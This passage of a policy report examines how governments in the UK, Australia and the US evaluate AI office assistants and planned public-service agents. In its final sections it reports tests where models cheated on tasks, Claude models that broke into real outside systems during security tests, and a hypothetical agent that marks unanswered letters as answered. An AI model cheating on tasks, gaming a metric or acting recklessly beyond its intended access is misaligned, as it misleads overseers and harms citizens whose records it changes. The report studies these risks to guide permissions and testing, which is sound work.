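The systems around the model caused some of its apparent failures. The Australian Treasury's security settings limited what Copilot could find online, and a newer model would face the same limits. Sonia Patel, the UK government's interim chief technology officer, told a conference that AI wouldn't succeed if departments simply added it to fragmented systems, inconsistent data and ageing infrastructure (Trendall, 2026).

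The effect of better models on time savings is harder to predict. Suppose an official spends two hours a day reading and drafting, and an assistant from 2024 saves her 26 minutes of that. A new model that produced perfect drafts instantly would save her the full two hours if she sent them unread, but only 80 minutes if she spent 40 minutes checking them. As models get better at writing, further savings depend more on how much checking she can safely skip.

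### What a better model won't change

Volunteers who test more capable systems will still be keener than their colleagues, so their answers will overstate what an average official would gain. Evaluators can also repeat basic design mistakes with any model. Markson reports that the UK's coding trial didn't track participants across its three surveys, which made it hard to tell whether anyone's satisfaction or productivity had changed.

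Measuring results remains difficult for reasons mostly unrelated to the technology. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reviews a year of work on a group of public sector AI projects. Teams often struggled to show value early on, and they had problems with procurement and the state of their data. Departments also duplicated one another's work, which spread central support across many separate projects. A more capable model might help clean up the data, but departments would still need to coordinate to avoid duplicating work.

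Staff may find the rules even harder to follow as the systems change faster. Kalbir Sohi, the UK's first government chief AI officer, said at the same conference that much of the government's February 2025 AI playbook was already out of date. He was under pressure to publish a new version but expected it would soon be wrong again. He would rather pass on what departments such as the Home Office had found to work. That would be quicker than writing central guidance, but it relies on departments knowing what worked, and most have measured little beyond time and satisfaction.

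Review is also likely to keep lapsing, since a better model gives reviewers even fewer errors to find.

### Could better models make checking unnecessary?

There is a good case that more capable systems could do at least much routine work without review. A sufficiently accurate model would leave fewer errors with no checking than a weaker one leaves after careful review.

Models can do some of the checking. The invented references in Deloitte's report and in Tromsø's school plan got through because nobody looked them up. An agent could look up every reference in a few minutes and flag any that didn't exist. On this view, many of the failures in the trials are temporary, and a department that builds elaborate human review around them is designing for the weaknesses of 2024 models.

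This argument is convincing for errors that someone can find by comparing the output with its source. It is weaker when the source lacks the necessary facts. An otherwise excellent answer about the winter fuel payment could still be wrong if the pensioner didn't mention rental income and the system didn't ask about it.

A department would also need to know that its error rate had fallen. If a random sample contains no serious errors, a rough rule gives the highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

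highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ number of documents checked

Specialists would have to check about 300 documents and find no serious errors to show that such errors affect fewer than 1% of documents, and about 3,000 to show that they affect fewer than one in 1,000. Experts marked hardly any output in the office assistant trials, so the trials give departments no baseline for deciding when to stop checking. It seems reasonable to drop review one task at a time, after a test of this kind. A department that dropped it because the newest model is impressive would be assuming a low error rate without measuring it.

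### Australia's GovAI Chat

Australia is testing newer models on a large scale with GovAI Chat, a general office assistant. The Department of Finance's *GovAI Chat alpha trial now open* describes it as bringing commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude into a system the government controls. Staff can use it to draft briefs, condense long documents, generate policy options and reword text, but they remain responsible for the results.

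The first trial, called the alpha, was due to start in April 2026 with up to 5,000 public servants, and it finished on 30 June. A second trial, the beta, began on 27 July with new models, better web search and better handling of large documents, according to GovAI, the government's AI programme. iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* reports that the choice of models has grown considerably.

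Participants in the alpha were again volunteers. GovAI asked staff to register their interest, then planned to select a mix of roles, agencies and backgrounds. This should reduce the excess of IT staff that distorted Australia's Copilot trial, but it can't correct for volunteers being more enthusiastic than other staff. Beta participants commit an hour a week to using the tool for ordinary work, answering short surveys and reporting problems.

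*GovAI Chat* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists the measures the team is considering: time saved, satisfaction, gains in confidence, the number of returning users, and a net promoter score, which is the share of users keen to recommend a product minus the share who aren't. The team will break down the results by type of job. The number of returning users is the most trustworthy measure because the software can record it without asking anyone. None of the listed measures tests whether the output is correct, and the entry doesn't mention a comparison group.

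GovAI called the alpha feedback "integral" when it announced the beta, but it gave no figures. Any figures it publishes from the alpha will be for earlier models. If satisfaction is higher in the beta than in the alpha, the cause could be the new models, the new features or a different mix of participants.

GovAI could distinguish between these explanations, because alpha users keep the old version until their agency moves to the new one. If agencies move at different times, GovAI could give staff on both versions the same tasks and compare their work. This would cost little, but it would be less reliable than a randomised trial because better-prepared agencies might move first.

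The trials also leave out sensitive work. The government designed GovAI Chat to handle PROTECTED information, but participants may enter only public information and material with the lower classification of OFFICIAL. A separate trial of AI search at the Australian Tax Office had reached the first of two phases in December 2026, according to iTnews' *ATO to trial AI smart search in two phases*.

### Six prompts in five weeks

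The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages property and purchasing for the federal government, evaluated its own chatbot partly from usage records. GSA reported that 3,959 employees, about 35% of its workforce, used the chatbot in the first five weeks. Among those users, the median was six prompts, or roughly one a week.

Users in the UK's cross-government Copilot trial reported saving 26 minutes a day. Even if each of those six prompts had saved that much, the median user would have saved 156 minutes over 25 working days, or about six minutes a day. People may use a chatbot more once they are used to it, or less once the novelty has gone, so five weeks of data aren't enough to estimate the long-run figure.

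The US agency's survey had 281 respondents, and frequent users were more likely to reply. The agency could see this bias, which the Australian Treasury's evaluators could only suspect in their own trial.

The agency's chatbot offered a choice of models, but 82% of users never changed the default. When a government adds better models to a menu, as Australia has done, most staff are therefore likely to keep using the default. An evaluation of the chatbot then largely measures that one model, even if a more capable one is available.

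Only 16% of users rated any of the chatbot's responses, so ratings are also a poor way to find errors. These figures cover one agency's launch and can't be generalized to the wider range of tools US agencies have rolled out in 2026.

### The UK's plans for agents

In August 2025 the UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* proposed agents that would deal with public services on a person's behalf. For someone moving house, an agent could update the address on their driving licence, register them with a doctor and put them on the right electoral roll. The government planned to build a prototype with an AI company over six to 12 months, evaluate it before each new stage, and possibly offer it nationally from late 2027. It claimed that agents could already "reliably complete basic admin tasks", although the pilot was meant to test whether they could.

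The government chose Anthropic to help build and pilot the first version, starting with jobseekers. The company describes an assistant that gives career advice, helps people find training and directs them to the right service. It will remember earlier conversations, though users can control what it keeps or opt out. Most of this is closer to advice than to action, which makes it a safer place to start, but a successful pilot wouldn't show that the same system could be trusted to change someone's driving licence.

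Anthropic's announcement contains no results or accuracy target. The government has said only that the technology must be reliable and accurate enough for people to use. In June 2026 Christine Bellamy, a senior official at the Government Digital Service, called agents the area with "the biggest work to do" and probably the most potential, as Trendall reports.

The Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) describes a 12-month partnership, starting in January 2027, that will explore whether combining records from different public services can help advisers spot 16 to 24-year-olds who need support. Trained professionals will make every support decision, and the partners must agree rules on data sharing and privacy before they use personal information. Advisers could still overlook someone who isn't flagged, so an evaluation would have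 to look at the young people the software missed.

Private agents will reach public services whether or not the government builds its own. Technology companies already sell personal agents, and in November 2026 four UK regulators asked them in a letter to discuss new products early and openly. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) welcomed the letter but noted that the regulators deal mainly with harm to consumers. To his knowledge, nobody senior in government had published a position on private agents that use public services for citizens. He argues that the rules for those services shouldn't simply copy those for shopping, because the consequences can be profound and correcting mistakes is a different problem. A shop can refund a wrong order, but a benefits office may have to work out whether a false statement came from the claimant or the software.

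Departments may soon have more freedom to experiment. Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service, has proposed small "Frontier Teams" that would redesign services around AI, with appropriate guardrails as the overriding principle. In *What the Cabinet Secretary's new Frontier Teams will need*, Loosemore (2026) says these teams should learn how agents use their services, and warns them against spending a new £50 million AI fund on scattered chatbots and Copilot licences.

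### When the mistake is an action

A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline from a chatbot can check it before relying on it. But if an agent registers her at the wrong address, it has already changed a record, so her polling card goes to another house and she may not find out until election day.

Agents also have more chances to go wrong, because one request can involve many steps. Suppose the house move takes 12 steps across three services, and the agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others. The chance of completing the whole move correctly is 0.99 to the power of 12, or about 89%, so roughly 11 people in 100 would end up with at least one mistake. An agent might catch some mistakes by checking its own work, but it could also misread the new address at the start and repeat the error in all three services.

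Asking the user to approve all 12 steps wouldn't protect them much, because many people would soon click through without reading. It makes more sense to ask only before the few steps that are hard to undo, such as submitting a claim, sending a payment or withdrawing an application. The approval screen should show the exact information the agent is about to send. If it shows only the agent's summary, the user may approve a form without seeing the wrong figure in it.

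Permissions matter more for an agent than for an office assistant. Copilot could show officials files that they should never have been able to open. An agent with the same access might edit those files or email them to someone. A department therefore has to decide separately what each agent may read, change, send and spend. A jobseeker's assistant that can search vacancies and save a draft application, but can't submit a benefit claim, can do only limited harm even when the model behaves badly.

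Recent tests of agents in other settings suggest that departments should plan for bad behaviour. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan (2026) measured how often models cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from under 1% of runs to more than 60%, and two of Google's models cheated in 8% and 63% of runs. A department that switches to another model, even one from the same supplier, therefore can't assume its earlier test results still hold.

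In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

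Neither Gray Swan nor Anthropic tested civil service work, so their results don't give a failure rate for an agent that helps people find jobs. Anthropic's cases are still relevant to deciding what permissions an agent should have, because the harm depended on what the models could access, whatever their instructions said about a simulation. An agent could also cheat at routine office work. If told to clear a backlog of unanswered letters, it might mark them all as answered, and a manager who checked only the backlog figure would think it had answered them.

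The UK has begun to fund tests closer to this problem. Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2026) describes a pilot that will test agents among simulated colleagues and adversaries before anyone deploys them. In a simulated office, testers could give an agent the backlog and then check the letters to see whether it had answered them.
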